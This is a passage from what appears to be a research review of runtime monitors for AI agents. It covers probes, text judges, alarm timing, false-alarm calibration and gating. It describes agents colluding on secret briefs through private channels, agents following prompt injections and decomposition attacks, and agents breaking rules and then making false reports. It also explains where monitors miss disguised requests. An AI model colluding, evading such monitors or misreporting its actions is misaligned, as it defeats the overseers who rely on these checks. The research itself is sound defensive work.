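The steps in the claim that a monitor can predict the call "up to two steps early" are checkpoints around a single tool call: after the injected text, before the choice of tool and before execution. Each trajectory has only these three, so two steps is the longest lead the design allows, and it doesn't correspond to two earlier actions by the agent. The logistic probe was about as accurate two steps before the call (0.878) as one step before (0.871), so nothing suggests that it detected a decision as it formed.

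The sampling settings may explain this. Sinha ran the models at temperature 0, where the same context always produces the same action, so by Jia and colleagues' measure, all of the variation in outcomes was fixed once the model had read the injection. The experiment shows that a monitor can predict which attacks will succeed, but not how soon it detects a decision that is not yet determined when the agent reads the attack.

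False alarms were also frequent. At the threshold that caught 90% of unsafe calls, the logistic probe also flagged 34% of the attacked-but-safe cases, and the text classifier flagged 39%. On other attack templates, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.572 while the text classifier's was 0.794, but these templates produced only 33 unsafe calls.

### Agents that refuse to collude

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found the same confusion in groups of agents. In their main benchmark, three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B discuss a decision for four rounds and then vote. In some episodes, one or more agents receive a secret brief to steer the group toward the worse option. If several agents receive the brief, they also get a private channel. The monitor sees the public messages and each agent's activations, but not the brief or the private channel.

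Mohsin and Rahman describe three pitfalls in testing such monitors, one of which is scoring an episode after the vote, when the outcome is already visible. A rule that only looked for votes for the worse option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but caught nothing before it. For two language models that read the public discussion, AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to judge before the vote.

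A second pitfall is to compare agents who received the instruction only with agents who didn't. Mohsin and Rahman added "decliners", who receive the same brief plus a note that they have decided not to take part. A published collusion probe could not distinguish colluders from decliners (AUROC 0.46). A reimplementation of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of decliners and 19% of ordinary agents. Its alarm therefore multiplies the odds that an agent is a colluder rather than an ordinary agent by 4.6 (1.5 nats), but the odds that it is a colluder rather than a decliner by only 1.04 (0.03 nats).

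A probe trained with decliners among the negatives still mostly learned to recognize an instruction that nobody had declined. It separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00) and caught 86% of collusion attempts before the vote, with false alarms in 1% of harmless episodes. But when Mohsin and Rahman removed the brief and the private messages from the context and scored the same public messages again, its AUROC fell to 0.61. Removing text gives the probe unfamiliar input, which could explain part of the drop. The probe also flagged 59% of the episodes in which agents received the brief and never acted on it.

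The third pitfall is comparing a probe with text monitors that can't see all the text the model was given. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote, so the public discussion contained little evidence of collusion. A classifier given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts. The probe outperformed text monitors largely because it used activations computed from the hidden brief, and Gao's proposition warns about this case of withheld text.

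Mohsin and Rahman's live alarm caught 93% of attempts, with a median delay of zero rounds and false alarms in 0.8% of harmless episodes. They count the delay from the round in which the brief arrives, and the probe mostly detects that arrival. The delay is therefore measured from exposure to the brief and doesn't show how soon the probe responds to an agent's decision to collude.

The study defines three ways to combine an agent's scores over time: the latest score, the average so far, and CUSUM. The live alarm uses the latest score. Combining scores across rounds could hardly have made it faster, because the score jumps as soon as the brief arrives. Averaging could even have slowed it down. If the brief arrives in round 3, the average includes two ordinary rounds and rises by only a third of the jump. CUSUM might be more useful for a weaker signal, such as the agent's own choice.

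To isolate that choice, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the brief and told them they could decide whether to follow it. A probe trained to separate agents who colluded from those who declined reached an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios. With the brief and private messages removed, it still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73, so some of its signal follows the decision. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, its best version caught only 45% of attempts, and adding more examples of agents who colluded did not help. Its worst false alarms came from agents who coordinated honestly in private, which suggests that it partly detects agreement of any kind.

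### Monitors that follow the model's refusal

A monitor that responds to the model's decision may still fail when the model's own judgment fails. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) studied this by testing 38 activation monitors on 15 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using single prompts rather than agents. The monitors had to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, including harmful requests reworded to sound legitimate and harmless requests reworded to sound alarming.

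They needed a way to tell whether a score follows the request or the model's plan to refuse it. For each pair of models, they looked only at prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which model A's score predicts A's own refusals on these prompts, and π_BA the same for B. Their statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If the score depends only on the request, each prompt gets the same score for both models. The models did opposite things, so that score can't match the behavior of both, and Π is 0. If each model's score tracks what that model does, Π is positive. Π was 0.49 for the probability that a model starts its reply with a typical refusal, which directly reflects its plan.

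The models refused a median of 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues set each threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. Latent Guard, a published monitor, compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts.

| Monitor | Harmful prompts caught | Π |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% | – |
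| Latent Guard at the end of the request | 23% | 0.05 |
| Latent Guard just before the reply | 44% | 0.42 |
| Text classifier on sentence embeddings | 35% | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% | 0 |

Latent Guard raised an alarm earlier than the refusal only when it read the activations just before the reply, where its score largely followed the model's own decision. The same was true across all 38 monitors, as each one that was clearly earlier than the refusal had a Π of at least 0.25.

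Such a score rises when the model is about to refuse. For example, one prompt asked for synonyms for "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Gemma-3-12B refused, and Latent Guard flagged the prompt just before the reply. Llama-3-8B answered the same prompt, and Latent Guard did not flag it. This is the opposite of what an operator who wants to stop harm needs, because the alarm is most likely in runs that would have ended safely anyway.

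Just before the reply, Latent Guard caught 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused, but only 18% of those it answered. Many of the answers were harmless, however. In an audit of 135 replies that a simple phrase search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial, sanitized or differently worded refusals.

Llama Guard 3, an independent monitor, caught about the same share of answered prompts (19%), so this comparison gives no evidence that Latent Guard missed more of them. The concern is that Latent Guard's misses depend on the model's decision, so a disguise that persuades the model to help also lowers Latent Guard's score. For example, Gemma-3-12B explained common techniques for fabricating invoices when the request claimed to be for fraud prevention, and Latent Guard did not flag it. Llama Guard 3 missed that request too, but an attacker would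 have to fool it separately from the model.

### Controls for a delay measurement

Measuring detection delay requires harmless runs under the same pressure as the harmful ones. The threshold should limit false alarms both on ordinary runs and on runs in which the agent read the attack or received the instruction but behaved well. Ideally, the agent should behave well without being told to, because a probe can learn to recognize a note telling the agent to decline. The closest match is a set of reruns from the same state in which some end in harm and others do not.

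For each run, the researcher should measure the alarm's delay both from the agent's exposure to the injection and from its commitment to comply. If alarms come equally often and equally soon after exposure whether or not the agent complies, the monitor has detected the attack rather than the decision. Such a monitor can still be useful to an operator who wants to stop every agent that reads an injection, but a text filter that checks tool results for injections might do the same job.

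The harmless runs should also include the same action when it is permitted. Fayyazi and colleagues' training runs included this control, but Raghav's training runs and Sinha's experiment did not. Sinha counts a case as unsafe if Qwen's first call names one of the attacker's tools, such as the one for sending email, so his probe may partly detect that Qwen is about to use such a tool for any reason. Sun, Liu and colleagues, whom Sinha cites, predicted from activations whether a model needed a tool, with AUROCs of 0.89–0.96 and no attacker involved. Testing Sinha's probe on cases in which the user asks the agent to send an email would show how much of its signal is specific to the attack.

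Finally, a probe should be compared with a text baseline that has the same labels, context and false-alarm limit. In the collusion study, a word-count classifier caught 20% of attempts using the agents' messages, while one that could read their prompts and private messages caught 49%. On new tasks, Sinha's logistic probe beat a simple text classifier by 0.12 in AUROC, but beat a better classifier that read the same text by only 0.015.

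## Scoring the timing of alarms and counting false alarms per task

Most benchmarks for monitors credit a flag on a harmful run no matter when it comes, but some newer ones also score its timing. To use their results, an operator must know which alarms count as timely and whether a false alarm means one flagged reading or one interrupted task.

### Alarms soon after the first rogue step

StepShield, the benchmark that counts from an agent's first rogue step, contains 9,213 runs of coding agents, each three to 20 steps long. They include 639 pairs of a rogue run and a clean run on the same task. The other 7,935 runs form a test set in which only 8.1% are rogue, because most runs in real use are harmless. Language models wrote all the runs from prompts that specified the violation and the step where it should begin, so the change point is scripted and doesn't come from an agent's own decision.

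Felicia and colleagues, who built StepShield, score timing in three ways:

- The early intervention rate is the share of detected rogue runs in which the alarm comes within a set window after the first rogue step, by default three steps.
- The intervention gap is the number of steps from the first rogue step to the alarm, which is the detection delay in steps.
- Tokens saved is the amount of text the agent would still have produced if the alarm had not stopped it.

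The tokens-saved metric is easy to compute because it needs no label for the first rogue step. But it gives the best score to an alarm at the start of a run, so it can't replace the other two.

On the paired runs, a language-model judge built on GPT-4.1-mini had an early intervention rate of 59%, compared with 26% for a static analyser, which searches each step for suspicious patterns. The judge also had a higher false-alarm rate, flagging 36% of the clean runs compared with the analyser's 19%. The early intervention rate excludes missed runs. The judge detected 62% of the rogue runs, so it caught only about 37% of all rogue runs in time.

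Felicia and colleagues later added 216 runs from templates they had not used while developing the monitors. The results on these runs look very different.

| Monitor | Clean runs flagged | Rogue runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Share of all rogue runs caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 78% | 86% | 23% | 20% |
| Judge, GPT-4.1-mini | 5.6% | 95% | 89% | 85% |
| Judge, o4-mini | 0.9% | 88% | 97% | 85% |
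| Judge, Claude Opus 4 | 5.6% | 93% | 93% | 86% |

The static analyser flagged most of the rogue runs, but over three-quarters of its alarms came on harmless steps before the violation. Alarms at random times would have had an early intervention rate of 24%, about the same as the analyser's. The last column multiplies recall by the early intervention rate. This removes the apparent lead of o4-mini, which was quick on the runs it caught but missed more runs.

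The analyser's false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 78% on the new templates, while the judge's fell from 36% to 6%. Felicia and colleagues explain that the clean runs in the original pairs came from the same templates as the analyser's patterns, which made those runs artificially easy for the analyser and hard for the judge. The source of a benchmark's clean runs can therefore change how monitors rank.

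The three-step window is also lenient for many kinds of harm. If the first rogue step uploads customer data, an alarm two steps later comes too late to prevent the leak. The judge's early intervention rate on the paired runs was 34% with a one-step window, 59% with three steps, and 91% with ten. An operator should choose the window based on how quickly the harm becomes irreversible.

*CatchBench* (2026) gives monitors the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a finished run and tests how well they predict whether the agent will fail, so it doesn't need a labelled change point. This shows how much of a run a monitor needs, but it doesn't measure detection delay.

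### Alarms before the first harmful step

Alarms can also come too early, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) counts this as a problem. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of agents facing either prompt injections or decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests.

Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes with the tool call that achieves the attacker's goal. In one decomposition attack, the agent drafts an email designed to steal passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls inside the window, so a monitor that first raises an alarm on the draft at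 message 14 gets no credit.

Pramod and colleagues allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless runs. Under this limit, most monitors flagged 78–96% of the decomposition attacks but raised their first alarm inside the window in only 14–50%. The table shows four zero-shot monitors built on the same 26-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| What the monitor rates | Decomposition, flagged at any time | Decomposition, first alarm in window | Injection, first alarm in window |
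|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, read alone | 78% | 33% | 62% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | No threshold within the limit |
| The agent's current action, given the conversation | 94% | 43% | 95% |
| Suspicious quotes taken from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 90% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers picked the best threshold on the same data. Choosing it on separate runs lowered the Gemma monitors' in-window scores on decomposition attacks by about 12 percentage points on average.

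Almost all of the drop from the first column of results to the second came from early alarms. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of these and found that they often fell on preparatory steps. Only one came before any harmful content appeared. Many early alarms came only slightly before the window. The monitor that rates the whole conversation usually flagged the user's request just before the agent agreed to it. Allowing four extra messages before the window raised the scores of five monitors by 14–27 points. The start of the window is itself uncertain by a few messages, because language models labelled it and two of them agreed on the exact message in only 27 of 40 transcripts.

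The usefulness of an alarm on a preparatory step depends partly on what the operator wants to detect. In a decomposition attack, the user has a harmful goal from the start. An alarm at the draft email correctly flags the user, and the operator could respond by reviewing the account. The same alarm may be wrong as a forecast of what the agent will do, because the agent might still refuse to send the email.

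To test this, Pramod and colleagues built 1,644 "refusal twins", which copy a harmful transcript up to a certain message and then have the agent refuse. The two versions are identical before that message, so an alarm raised there can't distinguish the harmful one from its twin. With most of the underlying models, the monitors that rate the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of the twins in which the agent refused at the start of the harm window. With all but one model, the monitor that rates the whole conversation gave the refusal itself a suspicion score of 8.0–9.3 out of 10.

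An operator can rerun the agent from a particular preparatory step and measure the share q of runs that end in harm. Stopping the agent at that step is worthwhile if q × H is greater than (1 − q) × C, where H is the loss from the harm and C the loss from stopping a harmless run. If H is 20 times C, q has to exceed 1/21, or about 5%. A phishing draft might meet this condition in general office work but not at a company that runs security training, where employees write such emails as exercises. If a later alarm would still prevent the harm, waiting is better, since the agent may refuse in the meantime. An early alarm can then trigger closer monitoring instead of a stop.

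### From false alarms per reading to false alarms per task

StepShield and the misuse benchmark count a harmless run as a false alarm if the monitor flags it at least once. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which tests early warnings of agent failure on four benchmarks, does the same with successful runs. Many other studies instead report the share of individual readings that a monitor flags, which can make a disruptive monitor look acceptable.

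If each reading of a harmless run has an independent probability p of a false alarm, the monitor stays silent on all n readings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5% rate per reading, ten readings give 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Under the same assumption, a monitor that judges each reading separately has an average run length (ARL) of 1/p. The last two columns below show what the operator needs in order to interrupt only 5% of harmless runs.

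| Readings per run | Runs interrupted at 5% per reading | Rate per reading for 5% of runs | ARL for 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 20 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.02% | 98 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.51% | 195 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.26% | 390 |

The required ARL grows in proportion to the length of the run. This adds fairly little delay for a detector that accumulates evidence, because its delay grows only with the logarithm of the ARL. At 0.5 nats per reading, doubling the length of the run adds about 1.4 readings to the delay. A monitor that judges each reading separately raises an alarm only when a single reading crosses the stricter threshold, so it is likely to lose recall.

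In practice, readings from the same run are rarely independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* bounds the run-level false-alarm rate between p and np for any kind of dependence, where p is the rate per reading and n is the number of readings per run. With ten readings at 5% each, the run-level rate is 5% if all the false alarms fall in the same runs and 50% if no run has more than one. The operator can't determine this rate from individual readings, however many there are, and has to count how many runs have a false alarm.

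Raghav's *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* reports false alarms per episode for a probe on Qwen3-32B. At the threshold that caught 82% of leaking calls, the probe flagged about 5% of calls in episodes where the agent refused throughout, which had a median of 23 scored calls. If the flags had been independent, about 69% of these episodes would have contained a false alarm. The actual figure was 59%, because the flags clustered. If every flag halted the agent, the operator would lose more than half of the episodes in which the agent was resisting the pressure.

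Raghav then raised the threshold until only about one refusing episode in twenty contained a flag. At that threshold, the probe caught 10 of 38 leaking episodes (26%) by the time of the leak. In two of those ten, it flagged an earlier call but not the leak itself. Requiring a second, text-based monitor to agree didn't help, as the best such pair caught nine episodes under the same limit on false alarms.

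The looser threshold is practical for sending individual calls to a reviewer, since 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks. An automatic halt needs the stricter threshold, at which this probe would miss about three-quarters of the leaks.

### Thresholds that don't carry over

Raghav chose the stricter threshold on the test episodes to show the trade-off. When he set it on the probe's training episodes instead, the probe flagged 29% of refusing test episodes rather than 5%. An operator never has the test episodes in advance, so a realistic evaluation requires setting the threshold on separate harmless runs and measuring the false-alarm rate on new ones.

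Gao ran such an audit on four datasets. In the one based on AgentDojo, a monitor read Qwen2.5-7B's activations just after the agent received a prompt injection and predicted whether the agent would follow it. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt. This is a stress test for systems that retry tasks, and a system that tries each task once would have fewer false alarms.

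A probe that averaged the activations over the whole input had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts. At the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt and flagged no harmless cases. Gao's method had set the threshold at the second-highest score among 100 harmless calibration cases, and no test case scored higher. Either a couple of unusual calibration cases had pushed the threshold up, or scores were generally lower on the new tasks. The AUROC can't show this problem because it depends only on how the test cases rank against each other.

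A probe on the last token erred in the other direction. At a threshold set for 10% false alarms, it flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases (18.7%), and a combination of the probe with text features flagged 20%. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the probability of at least 14 false alarms would have been about 0.2%, so the distribution had evidently changed. An overall rate can also hide where the false alarms occur. A text-based monitor at the 5% setting flagged 2.7% of all harmless cases but 14.3% of those in the Slack workspace.

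Probes can still help at low false-alarm rates. On a dataset of high-stakes requests, adding activations to a simple text classifier raised recall at the 5% false-alarm setting from 38% to 64%, with actual false-alarm rates below 1% for both. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a monitor specifically for false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A developer choosing by AUROC would have picked the worse monitor for that limit. The same approach failed at the 5% setting, where recall fell from 72% to 57%.

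### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

The number of harmless calibration cases limits how strict a guarantee can be. The most cautious threshold the data can support is the highest score among m harmless cases. Suppose that more than a share α of new harmless cases would exceed some threshold. The chance that all m calibration cases fall below it is then less than (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep the chance of such a misleading sample at or below δ, the operator needs

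m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a false-alarm rate of 5% with 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05, and m must be at least 59. At the same confidence, a 10% rate requires at least 29 cases and a 1% rate at least 299. With exactly 59 cases, the threshold is the highest harmless score, so the monitor may catch very little.

The cases also have to be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one case. Gao's fourth dataset, built from an office application for managing customers, had only 23 independent harmless task templates for calibration. This was too few even for a 10% limit, so the method set no threshold, even though the probe's AUROC on that dataset was 0.874.

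### A threshold on the latest score

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) found that a carefully set threshold on the latest score can do about as well as accumulating evidence, the approach favored by change detection theory. Their monitor scores an output after every step and raises the alarm when the score first crosses the threshold. To set the threshold, they count the harmless calibration outputs that would be flagged at any step, add one as a safety margin, and divide by the total number of harmless calibration outputs plus one. They choose the most sensitive threshold that keeps this fraction within the false-alarm limit. With 99 harmless outputs and a 5% limit, the threshold may flag at most four.

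This method limits the false-alarm rate on average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set can still allow too many false alarms. At a 5% limit, it needs only 19 harmless outputs. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version that limits the rate with high confidence, but this version requires more data and catches fewer unsafe outputs.

They compared both versions with e-valuator, a sequential test that Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues introduced in *E-valuator* (2025). At each step, e-valuator computes a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely all the scores so far are in a failing run than in a successful one. If the true probabilities were known, an alarm at a ratio of 1/α would interrupt at most a share α of successful runs, whatever their length. E-valuator has to estimate them, using a classifier for each step. When Schirmer and colleagues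 used the threshold 1/α with these estimates, the false-alarm rate exceeded the limit in one experiment. A second version of e-valuator avoids this by setting the threshold from the highest ratio in each successful calibration run.

*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, gives approximate results at a 20% limit on false alarms. "Position" is how much of the output had appeared when the alarm was raised, averaged over the outputs the monitor caught.

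| Outputs | Caught, latest score | Caught, e-valuator | Position, latest score | Position, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful single answers | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful conversations | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The simple threshold did as well or slightly better in the first three rows. It caught far fewer of the harmful conversations, but its alarms on those it caught came, on average, half as far into the output. This difference disappears when each missed conversation is counted as an alarm at 100%, which gives both methods an average position of 76%. The positions are measured from the start of the output, not from the first error or harmful sentence, so they are not detection delays.

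The scoring model probably explains much of the simple threshold's success. At every step, it reads the whole output so far, so its latest score can already include the earlier evidence, and accumulating the scores adds little. The quality of the score mattered more than the alarm rule, much as in Itkin's test on hallucinations. For harmful single answers, the researchers used a model fine-tuned to detect harm token by token, and both methods caught nearly everything. For conversations, they used the general-purpose safety model Llama Guard, and the history of scores helped. When they replaced the scoring model in the Mistral experiment with the model's own token probabilities, recall at a 30% limit fell from over 90% to about 50%.

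A single threshold also assumes that a given score means the same thing at every step. If scores on harmless runs tend to drift as the run gets longer, the threshold will be too loose at some steps and too strict at others. Like the other methods, a single threshold needs labelled calibration runs that resemble deployment runs.

Sadhuka and colleagues had reached a less favorable conclusion about plain thresholds. On HotpotQA questions with a 40% false-alarm limit, e-valuator caught 78% of failing runs, while a calibrated threshold on the latest score caught only 36%. But their false-alarm rates also differed: e-valuator interrupted 31% of successful runs and the plain threshold only 12%. This may be because the scores came from a language model asked to write down a probability. Such a model may give many runs the same round number, which prevents the operator from choosing a threshold with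 a false-alarm rate close to the limit. When scores are this coarse, a run's earlier scores can help separate it from others with the same latest score.

Choosing between the two methods therefore requires testing them. A threshold on the latest score is a sensible starting point if the score uses the whole history and separates harmful runs from harmless ones well. If the score is weak, coarse or based only on the latest step, a sequential test is worth the additional calibration data. Limits of 20–40% are also much looser than most operators could accept for an agent, and the methods may rank differently at 1%.

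### What a report of detection delay should state

Gao proposes that every claim about an alarm specify eight things: what the monitor predicts, what information it and its competitors can see, which cases count as distinct, when the monitor reads, what unit a false alarm is counted in, what it is compared with, how the threshold was set, and what an alarm costs. A report of detection delay needs some further details:

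- The event that starts the clock, who labelled it, and how closely the labellers agreed. If they often differ by two steps, a difference of one step between monitors means little.
- The share of harmful runs with an alarm before that event, in time, too late, and never. An average delay can't replace these four figures.
- The delay in seconds as well as steps, and the deadline that defines "in time".
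- The number of harmless runs interrupted at the same threshold, on data that played no part in setting it, with separate figures for ordinary runs and for runs under attack in which the agent behaved well.
- The result for alarms raised at random times with the same number of false alarms.

Such a report can be short, as in this invented example: "In 200 harmful runs, the alarm came within two steps (20 seconds) after the first unauthorized command in 70%, before the command in 5%, later in 10%, and never in 15%. Two annotators agreed on which command was the first unauthorized one in 94% of runs. At the same threshold, which we set on other data, the monitor interrupted one of 75 ordinary runs and two of 75 runs in which the agent resisted an attack. Random alarms at that rate would have come in time in 1% of harmful runs." Three interruptions in 150 harmless runs are compatible with a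 true rate of about 5%, so an operator with a 2% limit would need to test more harmless runs before relying on the threshold.

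## What monitors cost in time and what a timely alarm prevents

The time from an agent's commitment to the moment something stops it has four parts:

- waiting until the text or the activations contain enough evidence
- waiting until the monitor takes its next reading
- computing the score
- acting on the alarm, for example by halting the agent or asking a person

The first three parts add up to the detection delay, and the fourth is the response time. Lorden's formula covers the first part, and Nagaraj and Lee's formula for a monitor that checks at intervals adds the second. Neither includes the third, the time needed to compute a score, which can be longer than the other parts combined.

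In the earlier invented comparison, the text monitor had a delay of 58 tokens and the probe had a delay of 92. If an agent writes 50 tokens per second, those delays are 1.2 and 1.8 seconds. A text monitor that then reasons for half a minute before giving its verdict loses far more time than it gained over the probe.

### The same verdict in 33 seconds or a tenth of a second

Fayyazi and colleagues timed both kinds of monitor on an H100, a data-center GPU. Their text monitor, Qwen3.8-27B, read about 4,000 tokens per action and wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning before answering. A call took 33 seconds, and about one in ten took 55 seconds or more. The probe's calculation took 9–19 microseconds on an ordinary processor, using activations that the agent had already computed. Scoring took 32–97 milliseconds if the software had to run the agent's model again to obtain them.

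The table combines these figures with the length of each agent's turn. It excludes the time tools take to run and is based on the slowest probe.

| Agent | Agent's turn | Turns the agent could take during one monitor call | Turn plus text monitor | Turn plus probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 5.8 s | 5.7 | 39 s | 5.9 s |
| Gemma-4 | 8.8 s | 3.8 | 42 s | 8.9 s |
| Qwen3.8 | 30 s | 1.1 | 63 s | 30.1 s |

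Suppose the text monitor runs without pausing the agent. Its output on a harmful call arrives 33 seconds after the agent has finished reasoning. If the action takes effect at once, the lead time is about minus 33 seconds, even for a perfectly accurate monitor. Starting the monitor one action earlier gains only one turn, or 5.8–30 seconds, and forecasts from that point are much less accurate.

A gate that holds every call until the verdict arrives avoids the negative lead time but makes the user wait. On a task with 20 actions, the text monitor would add 11 minutes and the probe less than two seconds.

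Batching reduces the GPU time the text monitor uses per call but doesn't make it faster. When Fayyazi and colleagues processed 24 calls together, each used 3.2 seconds of GPU time, about a tenth of what a single call uses. But if one GPU does all the work, the batch takes more than 75 seconds, so a verdict could come later than it would from a call processed alone. Even if the monitor reuses its earlier reading of the transcript, it needs 4–64 times as much computation as the agent's own turn, while the probe needs about a hundred-millionth of the turn's computation.

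A text monitor can be faster if it reasons less, but it may then miss more. In Jia and colleagues' tests on prompt injections, DeepSeek was a much better monitor with reasoning than without it. A trained text classifier is another option. The one in Fayyazi and colleagues' study only counts words and adds up weights, yet it was about as accurate as the probe just before the call. Their timing comparison leaves it out, but a classifier of this kind should take a small fraction of a second. The 33-second delay therefore comes from using a language model that reasons about each action, not from reading text as such.

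### One gated turn often only postpones the violation

To find out what a fast alarm prevents, Fayyazi and colleagues connected the probe to an automatic response called steering. They sampled several continuations from the same state and separated those that broke the rule from those that didn't. The difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction that points away from the violation. When the probe flags a proposed tool call, the software discards the call and has the agent rewrite the turn while adding this direction to its activations at five layers.

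The tests restarted agents twice, once with the gate and once without, just before a point where they had broken the rule in an earlier run. This makes violations far more common here than in fresh runs. Each cell in the table shows the violation rate without the gate on the left and with it on the right. The last three columns cover 6 or 12 more turns of each run.

| Agent | One gated turn, violations in that turn | One gated turn, violations by the end | Every action gated | Gated, with an approver for repeated flags |
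|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 41% → 5.5% | 65.5% → 57.5% | 68% → 15% | 70% → 9% |
| Qwen3.8 | 26.6% → 4.3% | 40.2% → 23.4% | 41% → 5% | 41% → 7% |
| Muse | 17.5% → 9.5% | 40.5% → 34% | 38% → 17% | 35% → 20% |
| gpt-oss | 68.5% → 51% | 81% → 64% | 77% → 63% | 78% → 60% |

The gate prevented most of Gemma-4's violations on the gated turn, but 70% of the prevented violations happened over the next six turns, so a test that ended after the gated turn would have overestimated the gate's effect. The share was 59–65% for Qwen3.8 and Muse and 16% for gpt-oss. Steering changes one turn, but the agent still has the same task and obstacle in its context, so it often tries again. Gating every action catches many of these later attempts.

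A timely alarm can still fail to prevent harm. When Fayyazi and colleagues steered every restarted gpt-oss turn, whether or not the probe had flagged it, 57.5% of the turns still broke the rule. For this agent, the problem is probably the response to the alarm rather than the detection. The policy also runs the rewritten turn without testing it again, so a violation that survives steering is carried out. Testing the rewritten call might stop more violations, but it would add another turn's delay or an extra request for approval.

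Gating with the text monitor prevented about as many violations in the gated turn as gating with the probe, at a similar false-alarm rate on most of the agents. The probe's advantage in this experiment is therefore that it saves half a minute per action.

Stopping the action also prevented most of the false reports that tend to follow a violation. Across Gemma-4, gpt-oss and Qwen3.8, the gate and the approver cut the share of restarted runs that ended in a violation and a false report about it from 9.6% to 1.1%. Measures applied after the violation did much less. On Muse, gating every action cut this share from 16.8% to 5.1%, and steering the agent toward honesty when it wrote its report did not reduce it further.

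### An approver for repeated flags

Gating every action reduces how many authorized tasks agents complete, because the probe also flags some authorized actions and steering can lead the agent away from them. Gemma-4's completion rate on authorized tasks fell from 100% to 94%, and Qwen3.8's fell from 96.5% to 91.5%.

Fayyazi and colleagues therefore steer only on the first flag in a run. On every later flag, the software sends the proposed call to an approver before running it, so the agent can't hide a violation by asking for permission afterward. With this policy, Gemma-4 completed 100% of its authorized tasks, compared with 99.5% without any gate, and the other three agents stayed within half a percentage point of their ungated rates.

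The approver in these runs was a simulated official who applied the scenario's permission rule, so it never had to judge an unclear case. Qwen3.8-27B, given only the transcript, agreed with this official on 61% of 521 logged requests. It approved 65 requests that the official had denied, and none of those actions turned out to be unsafe. But it also denied 139 requests that the official had approved, because it was instructed to deny when authorization was unclear. In the worst case, these denials would lower Muse's completion of authorized tasks from 99.5% to 85%.

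Letting the model refer unclear cases to a person removed most of that loss, and the model referred 25% of the requests. These figures come from replaying logged requests, whereas in a live run the answer to one request would change what the agent does next.

Requests were rare on authorized tasks, at 0.12 per run for Gemma-4 and 0.51 for Muse. If a person took five minutes to answer each one, an authorized Gemma-4 task would wait an average of 36 seconds and a Muse task about two and a half minutes. Most tasks would not wait at all. As requests pile up, people can also stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as "approval fatigue" among users of its coding agent.

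### Attacks and rules the agent doesn't know it is breaking

The gate also worked against prompt injections in AgentDojo, but only after Fayyazi and colleagues retrained the probe on 29 of the benchmark's tasks, leaving the steering direction unchanged. On 68 other tasks, the share of successful attacks fell from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% for gpt-oss. Both agents did about as well as before on tasks without an attack. The gate interfered with 2.8% of Gemma-4's actions and 16% of gpt-oss's.

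Fayyazi and colleagues argue that the original probe responds to the agent's belief that an action is forbidden, which probably explains why it needed retraining. An agent that mistakes an injected instruction for the user's request doesn't hold that belief, and the original probe scored the resulting calls lower than ordinary ones.

The same limit appeared on τ²-bench, where agents handle airline customers under a written policy. There, gpt-oss broke the policy mostly because it hadn't checked whether an action was allowed. The gate did not reduce these violations, which occurred in 14.2% of runs without it and 15.0% with it.

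A rule lookup worked much better in a related test. Fayyazi and colleagues placed agents at 99 points where another model had gone on to break the policy. They added to the history a question about whether that action was allowed, along with the truthful answer that it was not. Gemma-4 and gpt-oss then never took the action, and Qwen3.8 took it once. For violations caused by ignorance, automatically checking the rule before each consequential action may be more useful than a faster alarm.

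### Cascades

A cascade puts a cheap monitor in front of an expensive one. The first monitor reads everything and passes a share q of its readings to the second. If the monitors cost c₁ and c₂ per reading, the average cost is

c₁ + q · c₂

The same formula gives the average waiting time. If a probe takes 0.1 seconds per action and passes 10% of actions to a text monitor that takes 33 seconds, the average wait is 3.4 seconds per action.

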